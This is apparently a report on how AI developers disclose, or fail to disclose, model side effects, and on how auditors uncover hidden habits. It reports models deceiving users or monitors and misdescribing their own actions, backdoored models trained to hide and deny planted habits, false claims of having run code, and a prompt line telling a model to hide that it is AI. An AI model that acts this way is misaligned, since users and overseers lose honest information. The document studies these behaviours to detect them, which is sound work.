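If every developer has tested its model, t, the score below which developers stay silent, is 0 and they all publish. If a quarter have not tested, t is 33, so a third of those that have tested stay silent. These silent developers have an average score of about 17, but buyers expect 33 because they cannot distinguish them from developers that never tested. If half have not tested, t rises to 41. Developers that have not tested therefore make it easier for others to hide bad scores. In April 2025, a ChatGPT user who noticed that OpenAI had published no sycophancy score for the new version could not have known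 whether OpenAI had found a bad score or had never measured one.

The theory also requires that developers be able to prove their claims, which a score from a company's private test does not do. A developer with a sycophantic model could choose an easy test and publish a good result, so buyers have reason to discount all such scores, including honest ones. An outside auditor can help by checking the private evidence and publishing only the conclusion.

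Finally, buyers have to agree on which findings count against a model. They would all prefer a model that makes fewer errors, but many of the people who tried HH preferred it, so a developer that proved its model flattered people less might lose customers.

### What developers disclose

The most systematic measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering their training data, models and how people use those models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, OpenAI and Anthropic were in the middle group, and xAI and the image company Midjourney were last with 14 each.

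Scores fell partly because the test was harder. Fifty-five of the indicators are new, only nine are unchanged, and the team raised the standard for several others. The mix of companies also changed, and fewer submitted their own reports, in which they could reveal new information. All 14 did so in 2024, but only seven of 13 did in 2025, and the team compiled the other six reports from public sources. Scores also fell for companies in both editions, by 14 points for OpenAI and 29 for Meta, but the new indicators applied to them too. The clearest evidence of growing secrecy is that some companies stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, gave its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Fewer companies than before describe the stages and objectives of their training, the details most useful for tracing side effects.

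Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help sell models, while reports of risk could lead to lawsuits.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This fits the economic theory, since a company's purchasing department is more likely than a private user to ask questions and be suspicious of silence. But IBM's score is more than twice Amazon's, and Amazon also focuses on businesses, so the type of customer can't be the whole explanation. One company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that serve businesses.

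The index is only indirect evidence about undisclosed tendencies. One indicator measures whether a company has published the response characteristics it wants its model to have, but none specifically covers characteristics it did not want. A company could score well without disclosing an important side effect.

System cards have similar gaps. xAI did not publish one for Grok 4 until six weeks after launch. Brundage and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the quality of reporting has declined, and found that cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods. The gaps are larger among image and video generators. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports finding no public card for several of 14 widely used systems, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine. Of the systems with cards, only OpenAI's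 Sora models had sections on child safety. A company may still have safeguards if its card lacks such a section, as the paper notes, but parents and regulators cannot tell from the card.

Some companies do not publish information even when the law requires it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found that as of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any of the training data summaries that EU law requires. Small open-source teams had, and four of the five summaries the researchers assessed met the legal standard, so large companies should be able to meet it too.

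A developer may also disclose late, whether to protect its reputation or to make sure its report is accurate. OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026, and in late September the company apologised for its response. It had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports.

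Unreleased models are even harder to learn about, because developers normally publish system cards at launch. In November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays the report and the companies' replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

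### The developers' side

Despite these incentives, developers sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. Often outsiders have already noticed the problem, as with the flattery and the goblins, so keeping quiet would gain the developer little. But OpenAI also published an estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Nobody else could have produced that figure, because it came from a sample of private conversations. OpenAI also explained what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, which the public had never used.

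A detailed admission can also improve a company's standing with well-informed critics. Willison criticised OpenAI's first post on sycophancy as thin, but was delighted with the second and compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure. It is much less clear whether such an admission has the same effect on ordinary customers or a jury.

Developers sometimes have a legitimate reason for secrecy. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that someone could pass on in a few sentences, such as details of an algorithm. The second kind is hard to protect once an outsider knows it. That risk is a better reason to withhold the cause of a tendency than to withhold the tendency itself. A competitor gains little from learning that a model gives up correct answers when users object, but might gain a lot from learning exactly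 how the developer designed the reward used in training. An exception is a tendency that helps attackers, such as obeying instructions hidden in a web page, which a developer may reasonably fix before describing it.

Developers also cannot list every habit of a model, and a longer list is not always better. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which a company publishes many measurements that do little for safety. But this defence is stronger for the goblins than for the flattery. Hardly anyone would have thought to test a model for mentions of goblins before they appeared, whereas OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT already prohibited sycophancy when the company launched HH without testing for it.

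## Finding tendencies by questioning the model

An outsider need not wait for a developer to test for a tendency or report it. Black-box access is enough to run an audit in six steps:

1. Choose the situations to examine, such as requests for medical advice or complaints to a shop's chatbot.
2. Write many different prompts for each situation, or collect them from real users.
3. Send each prompt several times, because a model chooses its words partly at random.
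4. Have a second language model, the judge, score every answer against a written description of the behaviour, and check some of its scores by hand.
5. Read the highest-scoring answers and form a hypothesis about when the behaviour occurs.
6. Test the hypothesis on prompts that played no part in suggesting it.

The last step, testing the idea on new questions, matters because any large batch of answers contains coincidences. Suppose four of a model's five rudest answers concern cats. If the auditor got the idea that cats make the model rude from those answers, the same answers cannot also confirm it. The auditor can test it by asking new questions about cats and matching questions about dogs, then comparing how rude the answers are.

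### Fixed question sets

The simplest method is to ask every model the same questions. Anyone can repeat the test, but it finds only what its designers thought to ask about, and the results depend on the wording.

*RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute test of whether models admit to being AI, gives an idea of how much wording matters. The team first asked 503 British adults when they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. Most cases involved customer service, so the team added Reddit threads on rarer situations such as scams. It then gave scenarios of these kinds to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with a machine. They typed or spoke 3,152 replies in five languages.

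People asked directly in only 31% of the replies. Others asked personal questions such as "Are you married?", proposed a video call, or told the suspected machine to ignore its instructions and provide a pancake recipe. More than a third of the replies contained no probing, partly because some participants misunderstood the task.

The main test used only direct questions, since a model that evades those fails a minimum standard of honesty. The team gave 17 text models and six speech models a role, such as a bank's customer-service agent, without telling them whether to reveal that they were AI. Disclosure rates among the text models ranged from 8% to 92%, with GPT-4o at 13%, GPT-5.1 at 86% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 92%. The wording of the question explained more of the variance in disclosure (26% in text and 37% in speech) than the choice of model did (18% and 10%), and the language explained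 only 1–3%.

These shares depend on what the test included. If the seventeen models had been nearly identical, the choice of model would have looked unimportant. Even the best model, Haiku 4.5, disclosed less than half the time on a substantial number of the questions, so a tester who picked an unlucky wording could have reached the wrong conclusion about it. Instructions also had a large effect. Adding "Never say you are AI" to the system prompt lowered the disclosure rates of the models that had done best to between 3% and 27%.

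Many auditors have a language model write their prompts, because it can produce thousands of them cheaply. Gausen and colleagues compared people's questions with 100 machine-written ones, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written 80. On a measure of how far apart two texts are in meaning, the average distance between two questions was 0.85 for people and 0.53 for the machine. It was 0.78 even among people's direct questions. A model with better instructions might have written more varied ones, but simply asking it for more of the same would not help much. If ρ is the average correlation between the effects of two wordings, then k prompts are worth only

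k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred prompts are worth about two.

User messages written by a model are also less convincing in longer conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that AI detectors easily flag messages from an assistant told to play a user. Models trained specifically to write like users came close to real people. Auditors can avoid the problem, at least for opening questions, by taking prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

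### Paired prompts

An auditor can test whether a feature of a prompt affects the answer by sending two versions that differ only in that feature. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 decide on two versions, with identical finances, of each of 2,500 loan applications. Adding a sentence saying that the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points.

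Only the pairs in which the decision changed provide evidence of an effect. If the sentence made no difference, the changes should go in each direction equally often. Chance alone produces a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 about 6% of the time among 100 changed decisions, but almost never among 1,000.

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the whole procedure. One language model read 30 of the applications and suggested features that might matter. Software then wrote paired versions and tested each feature on hundreds or thousands of applications. The team tested seven models on loans, hiring and university admissions. In hiring, several models favoured women, or candidates whose names suggested they were Black, by roughly three to five points. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured people who spoke Spanish, a preference that earlier manual studies had not covered.

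A search this broad will turn up false findings unless the auditor corrects for the number of hypotheses. Suppose an auditor tests 100 features that have no effect, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. About five features will pass, and the probability that at least one does is 99.4%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of hypotheses, so a result passes only if chance would produce it less than 0.05% of the time. Arcuschin's team used this correction, and the religion effect passed easily, since chance would produce such a result only about one time in a million. The count has to include hypotheses that the auditor tested and dropped. Readers can't make the correction themselves if a report lists only the successes.

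Changing only one feature is hard. Arcuschin's software sometimes generated unlikely combinations, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia, and a model might react to the oddness instead of the religion. The team had another model remove features whose paired versions differed in other ways, but such a filter can miss some of them.

Auditors can also vary many features at once. Järviniemi and colleagues used 12 on-off features, which have 4,096 combinations, too many to test for every model. They therefore set each feature at random and then estimated its separate effect. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, a conflict between the model's goals and people's, and instructions about avoiding misbehaviour or acting independently.

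### Rare habits and false alarms

If a habit appears in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a habit appears in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 100 random conversations has a less than 10% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 conversations. In general, the number needed is about 3/p, where p is the habit's rate, so a habit ten times rarer needs ten times as many conversations. An auditor who sees no cases in 3,000 random conversations can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have nearly 100,000 cases daily.

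Companies' services handle far more conversations than any test can. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a given behaviour, and uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen over many more prompts.

The judge's mistakes are a further difficulty. About three of the 3,000 conversations should contain the habit. Even a judge that is right 99% of the time, which is excellent by most standards, would wrongly flag about 30 of the others. If it also caught all three real cases, only about one flag in 11 would be correct.

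If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, it is possible to correct the total:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false alarm rate)

Here the judge flags 1.1% of conversations, so the formula gives (1.1% − 1%) / (100% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that without this correction, a judge's errors make low rates look too high. But in a single test of 3,000 conversations, the number of flags typically varies by about six by chance, twice the number of real cases. The auditor also has to estimate the false alarm rate from examples that people have labelled, and it is very hard to distinguish 1.0% from 1.1% that way. The correction therefore works much better for common behaviours than for rare ones.

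Retesting is more useful. A person can read all 33 flagged conversations in an afternoon. A second judge with the same error rate would leave an average of 0.3 false alarms if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. However, both judges may mistake politeness for flattery. The auditor can also resend each flagged prompt 100 times. If a prompt triggers the habit half the time, about 50 of the new answers will show it, while a prompt flagged by chance will produce about one false alarm.

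Resending a prompt works only when the habit depends on that prompt. If the habit is equally likely in every conversation, 100 more answers to the same prompt will probably contain no example, and an auditor might dismiss a real finding. The only solution then is a larger sample and a more accurate judge.

### Searching with investigator agents

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare habits, so auditors increasingly use software to search for the prompts most likely to reveal them. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a search tool called SURF, which starts with a description of a failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user. It combines up to five random prompt features, such as "in Russian" and "asks for a yes or no", has a language model write prompts that fit, and scores the answers. Features that led to high scores are more likely to be chosen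 in the next round. Each round typically has 360 prompts.

The tool found odd behaviour in several leading models of 2025. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the right answer was 13. To rule out flukes, the team reworded the best 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. In most of the experiments, the failures persisted in tens of percent of answers, far too many to be due to chance.

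Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of ordinary requests instead of single prompts. One model was much more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when people asked in Chinese about future technology and wanted the answer as a list. A category is more useful than a single strange prompt because other users are likely to write requests that fall within it.

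Neither search measures how common a failure is in ordinary use, because both are designed to find the worst cases. To estimate that, an auditor has to multiply the failure rate within a category by the category's share of real requests. If 40% of answers in a category are bad and the category accounts for one request in 10,000, it produces one bad answer per 25,000 requests.

An investigator agent can hold a whole conversation with the model under test. The best-known example is Petri, which Anthropic released as free software in October 2025. Its auditor model reads a short instruction, such as one about a user in a manic episode, then invents the user, writes a system prompt and talks to the model under test for up to 30 turns. It also makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. If one approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and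 try another. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as unprompted sycophancy and cites the messages that support each score. Petri now includes more than 170 instructions and 38 qualities to score, according to its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares models from several companies. Two auditor models each worked through 181 instructions once, and judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored all 362 conversations per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it when questioned. Newer models have since succeeded all three. Anthropic designed the test and its own model scored near the top, although using judges from three companies makes simple favouritism less likely.

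Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on how many of the instructions could provoke a given behaviour. Petri also would not reliably find a rare habit that its instructions do nothing to provoke. A habit that appears in one conversation in 1,000 would have only a 30% chance of appearing at least once in 362 conversations. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that the instructions in Petri's first version concentrated on opportunities for serious sabotage. An auditor interested in everyday habits may need to write new instructions.

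In May 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software. The new version works with two add-ons, Dish and Bloom. Dish tests a model inside its real programming tool, such as Claude Code, with the system prompt that customers get. Bloom takes a description of one behaviour, generates scenarios and measures how often the behaviour occurs, so it suits an auditor who already has a hypothesis.

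Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains its investigators instead of instructing an existing model. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, aim for prompts in proportion to

P(prompt) × P(behaviour given the prompt)

The first factor favours prompts that someone might plausibly write, and the second favours prompts likely to produce the behaviour. The team first trains a model to guess the prompt from the answer, then improves it with reinforcement learning, which rewards prompts that make the behaviour more likely.

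With a very rare behaviour, almost every attempt fails, so the investigator gets hardly any reward to learn from. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a co-founder of Transluce describes a way round this that uses a helper model to produce examples of the behaviour. In the simplest case, every answer the helper writes shows the behaviour. If the helper gives an answer the probability q and the model under test gives it p, then

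log P(behaviour) ≥ average of log(p/q) over the helper's answers

If each of the helper's answers is a thousandth as likely to come from the model under test as from the helper, the model under test must show the behaviour at least once in 1,000 answers on average. The investigator can tell when changes to a prompt make the behaviour more likely, even if no sampled answer shows it. One such search found a prompt on which a Qwen model encouraged a simulated depressed user to harm themselves. But the calculation needs the probabilities the model gives to particular answers, so an investigator who can see only text replies cannot use it.

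### Having the model write the user's turn

Chat models receive a conversation as one long text, with markers showing where each speaker begins. An auditor who controls those markers can end the assistant's answer, open a user turn and let the model continue. The model then writes a likely user message. Post-training teaches the model to write as the assistant, so it may have learned to hide a habit in that role, but the messages it writes as the user may still reveal what its training conversations looked like.

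Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, trained a model to praise the work of Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. Ordinary questions rarely exposed this. But when the model wrote the user's part, it kept inventing people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator agent then posed as employees of different AI companies, asked for feedback, and found the favouritism. The invented users alone would have been weak evidence, because a developer might have innocent reasons to include such people in its training data.

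Most attempts produce nothing this useful. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested the technique on 11 open-weight models. When the models always produced the most likely next word, they rarely wrote a believable reply to the assistant, and many just repeated the original question. With more randomness, Qwen3.5-27B's rate of believable replies on mathematics problems rose from 0% to 22%. An auditor should therefore collect many random samples and look for recurring themes. The technique also requires control of the markers, which users of commercial chatbots do not normally have.

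### Comparing two releases

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent the same 1,000 WildChat prompts to two versions of a model to find changes that a developer has not described. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and another model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". A judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

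The team applied this to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview of its next version, and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The researchers confirmed both increases by counting, so these findings do not depend on a judge's opinion.

An auditor can use this method without first suspecting a particular tendency, but it can only find differences that appear in the answers. Researchers had planted in another model a hidden assumption that the user was a woman, and the method missed it because few of the prompts were likely to elicit it. Two batches of random answers from the same version of a model also differ a little, so an auditor should compare two such batches as a control.

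To measure how an update changes a model's behaviour, an outsider has to save the old version's answers before the developer withdraws it. Anyone who had saved GPT-4o's replies to a thousand ordinary requests before the April 2025 update, which made the model more flattering, could have sent the same requests to the new version and measured the change the weekend of the update.

### What a model's own account is worth

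Asking a model about its habits would be a much easier way to find them, and the answers are sometimes informative. Many of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues gave a secret habit readily disclosed it when asked, until further training taught them not to. But when the team altered the models' internal activity to make their answers more honest, the models often reported faults they did not have.

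Models are unreliable even about simpler facts. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus named Google as its developer until the questioner supplied its real name. A model learns to describe itself from its training text, which may include other assistants' descriptions of themselves. The answer can also depend on who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *User awareness in frontier models* that some models express less confidence about their own behaviour to AI researchers they recognise.

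A model's stated reasons for a decision may leave out what influenced it. In the loan experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the added sentence changed its decision. In one pair of applications, it called the debt a serious concern in the one it rejected, but said good credit outweighed the same level of debt in the one it approved. Either explanation would have seemed reasonable on its own.

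A model's report that it has a tendency is stronger evidence when models without the tendency rarely give the same report. Suppose that 40% of models that flatter users answer yes when asked whether they do, and so do 20% of other models. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model flatters users, a yes raises that chance to only about 18%, and a no lowers it to about 8%. An auditor can estimate the rate of false yes answers by putting the same question to models that earlier tests have cleared. The auditor can also treat the model's account as a prediction, by asking how it would answer 50 requests and then sending them in separate conversations.

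## Examining a model's internals and its training record

Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant praises weak business plans. Prompting can show how often this happens, but it may miss flattery triggered by a cue missing from the prompts, and it cannot show which part of post-training caused the behaviour. The model's internals and training records provide other kinds of evidence.

Each layer of a language model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Activations can contain information that never appears in the model's answer, such as a guess about the user's nationality. People cannot read the numbers directly, so auditors use tools that translate them, change them or compare them with another model's.

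### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in an activation rarely means anything by itself, because the model stores concepts as overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation h from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps most of the f's at zero for any one token. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. If those passages are full of phrases like "what a brilliant idea", they may call it "praise". If that feature becomes active while the assistant is still reading a business plan, the auditor might guess that the assistant will praise the plan regardless of its quality. The auditor can check this by giving the assistant both good and bad plans.

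A feature's name may be wrong, since one called "praise" might respond to advertising language. The dictionary may also lack the concept the auditor needs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the true features.

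The team also built autoencoders for real activations, with either the features or their pattern of activity fixed at random. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked just as well for editing a model's behaviour. A sensible name and a successful edit are therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses a feature. Kempf and colleagues found that a language model reading the answers from two versions of a model compared them about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

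### Describing activations in words

An activation oracle is a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). The training tasks included answering questions about a system prompt from activations alone, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after an activation.

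To use an oracle, the auditor runs the assistant on the business plan, saves some activations and inserts them into the oracle's prompt at placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation h becomes

h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where v is the saved activation and ‖ ‖ means length, so the inserted part is always as long as the activation it joins. The auditor then asks something like "Does the assistant think this plan is good?" If the oracle answers no while the assistant is praising the plan, the auditor has a reason to suspect flattery.

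The oracle is itself a language model, so it can produce a plausible answer without learning anything from the activations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested this on sycophancy in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They collected prompts on which a hint about the user's preference reversed Qwen3 32B's answer, although its written reasoning never mentioned the hint. The oracle had to distinguish these cases from ones without a hint. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, was between 0.55 and 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple classifier reached 0.77 on the same activations, but the team tested it on its training data.

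On other tasks the oracle often gave vague answers or invented details. When the model was solving a problem about arranging plates around a table, the oracle's output described the model as considering the letters of "BANANA". Many of the oracle's correct answers only restated words close to the activation, and an auditor could have read those words in the transcript. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends also running the oracle with no activations to see whether its answers change.

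*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes the poor result on sycophancy largely to the oracle's tendency to answer "No". On the paper's own sycophancy task, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, but it gave "Yes" a higher probability when the answer was sycophantic, with an AUC of 0.83. This explains Jakkli's result only if that team calculated its AUC from the yes-or-no answers themselves, because an oracle that always answers "No" would then score 0.5 whatever probabilities it assigned.

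Bauer and colleagues improved the training, but their oracles still frequently give fabricated answers. When asked to name a secret word, the oracles were right 47% of the time on a single attempt. Accepting an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised the accuracy of accepted answers to 94%, but only 19% of cases passed that filter.

The question put to an oracle can also suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by asking no specific question. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions.

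Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early checkpoint had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user even at points before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue that the user spoke Russian. The team suspected that somebody had translated the prompts of some fine-tuning examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. If an assistant flatters users, the descriptions might mention a user who needs reassurance or a grader who likes praise, and the auditor would search different training data in each case.

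The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. But the team could check only claims about the text. Nobody can directly check a claim that the model wants to please a grader, so such a claim needs support from other evidence, such as the faulty examples in the Russian case. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it produces about 500 tokens of description per activation.

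### Steering

Steering changes a model's activations and watches what happens to its answers. To steer an assistant towards or away from flattery, a researcher first calculates a direction:

v = average activation for flattering answers − average activation for honest answers

The researcher scales v to length 1 and adds a multiple of it to the activations at one layer, so that h becomes h + αv. A positive α should produce more flattery and a negative one less. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares the effect with that of ten random directions, because a large enough change in any direction can disturb a model. If v changes flattery much more than the random directions do, the auditor has evidence that v affects the behaviour, which a feature's name alone cannot provide.

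That does not show that the assistant flatters anyone in ordinary use. Steering can produce behaviour that the model would almost never show without it, and the auditor chose the examples of flattery that define v. Those examples may also cover only one kind of flattery. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares agreement with factual errors and agreement with opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for the two were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was −0.11. Steering Llama along the opinion direction changed its agreement with opinions by 59 percentage points, but steering along the factual direction changed it by only 19. An auditor who built the direction from factual questions could badly underestimate how much steering affects Llama's agreement with opinions.

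Some models may have no suitable direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding none for giving in to pushback.

Steering can also affect more than its target. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. According to *The geometry of yes*, a blog post summarising the paper, suppressing directions such as "happy" and "loving" made the model less sycophantic but harsher. An auditor who measured only sycophancy would have missed the harshness.

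### Comparing a model with its starting point

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can look directly at what the training changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on the same 10,000 samples of web text. They subtracted the old activations from the new ones and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions. To interpret these averages, they found the words each one corresponded to and used the averages to steer the fine-tuned model.

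The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the differences often revealed its subject. For a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When steered, the models wrote text much like their training data. Across 33 fine-tuned models, an investigator agent with this evidence identified at least the broad subject in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models.

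The team thinks the trace appears because, when every training example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. Removing the difference from the activations made the three models they tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, and ordinary chat training left little or none. A model fine-tuned only on compliments would probably show the trace, but an assistant that learned to flatter from a million varied examples might not, so an auditor who finds no trace can't rule out flattery.

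*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tries to separate an unusual habit from the other changes that fine-tuning causes. It tests two methods on the 56 AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues trained to have secret habits and not to admit them.

SVD rank truncation works on the weights. It subtracts each of the original model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned version and splits the difference into a sum of simple changes, strongest first:

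ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v is a pattern the matrix responds to, u is the pattern it produces, and σ is the strength of the effect. The auditor adds only the first term to the original weights and questions the resulting model. The auditor hopes that the strongest change contains the habit and the weaker ones contain the training to deny it.

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post about the same method, uses the example of an AuditBench model that flatters only Anthropic's researchers. When asked to confess a quirk, the full model replied that it sometimes hedged too much. The truncated version replied that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations, and suggested comparing its responses to different personas. The auditor could then run that comparison on the full model.

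In the post's experiment, an investigator agent read 15 such replies and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right for 85–98% of the models that had learned their habit from documents describing it, but for only 18–38% of those taught from example conversations. The method can undo a model's training to deny a habit, but it works only if the model is able to describe that habit. Before any training in denial, models taught from documents admitted to their habit 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for those taught from conversations. An assistant that picked up flattery in post-training is probably more like the models taught from conversations.

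AuditBench also suits the method because each of its models has a single planted habit. In a different model, trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the strongest change alone revealed none of the biases, and the three strongest changes together revealed three of them.

The paper's other method, adversarial decoding, looks for words that fine-tuning has made more likely but that are still too rare to show up in normal answers. A simple version of the idea scores each possible next token as

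score = p_new × (p_new / p_ref)ᵏ

where p_new is its probability in the fine-tuned model, p_ref is its probability in a reference model, and k sets how much the difference counts. Suppose the fine-tuned model is describing itself and gives "flatter" a probability of 0.1%, compared with 0.001% in the reference model, while both give "help" 20%. With k = 2, "flatter" scores 10 and "help" only 0.2, so the hidden word comes out on top.

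The paper reports that this method matches the performance of rank truncation. It can also work without the original model, by using a copy of the audited model with a safety-minded system prompt as the reference. The method needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which counts as grey-box access in the classification by Casper and colleagues, although the paper calls it black-box. A word can score highly because the two models differ in style, or because of the safety prompt, so the auditor still has to test what a high-scoring word suggests.

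It is easier to find some difference between two models than to find the one that matters. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that question two models and report how they differ. When the change was subtle, these agents did better than agents that could question only one model. When tested on a model trained to have a secret behaviour, they found real differences but not the secret behaviour itself. The post attributes this failure to the test model.

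### How easily a model learns the habit

An auditor who can fine-tune a model can use fine-tuning to test for hidden habits. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reason that a model with a hidden habit should need less training to show it openly than one without it. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B to overlook flaws in users' reasoning only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting tricks failed to distinguish it from a version without the habit.

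The team then fine-tuned both versions on 450 openly sycophantic answers, without the line about reviews, and updated only 5% of the weights. The version with the hidden habit became sycophantic faster. The auditor therefore does not need to know what triggers a habit, but does need to suspect the habit itself. To compare different habits, the team used the ratio

R = habit score after training some of the weights / habit score after training all of them

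They also tried the method on behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the trainable weights updated, R was 0.64 for this behaviour but zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model.

The choice of comparison matters because some habits are easier to learn than others. If every assistant learns flattery easily, a high R is weak evidence about any one of them. The best comparison would be a similar model that does not flatter, but one may be hard to find. The model learns nothing if too few weights are updated, and updating all of them hides the difference. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

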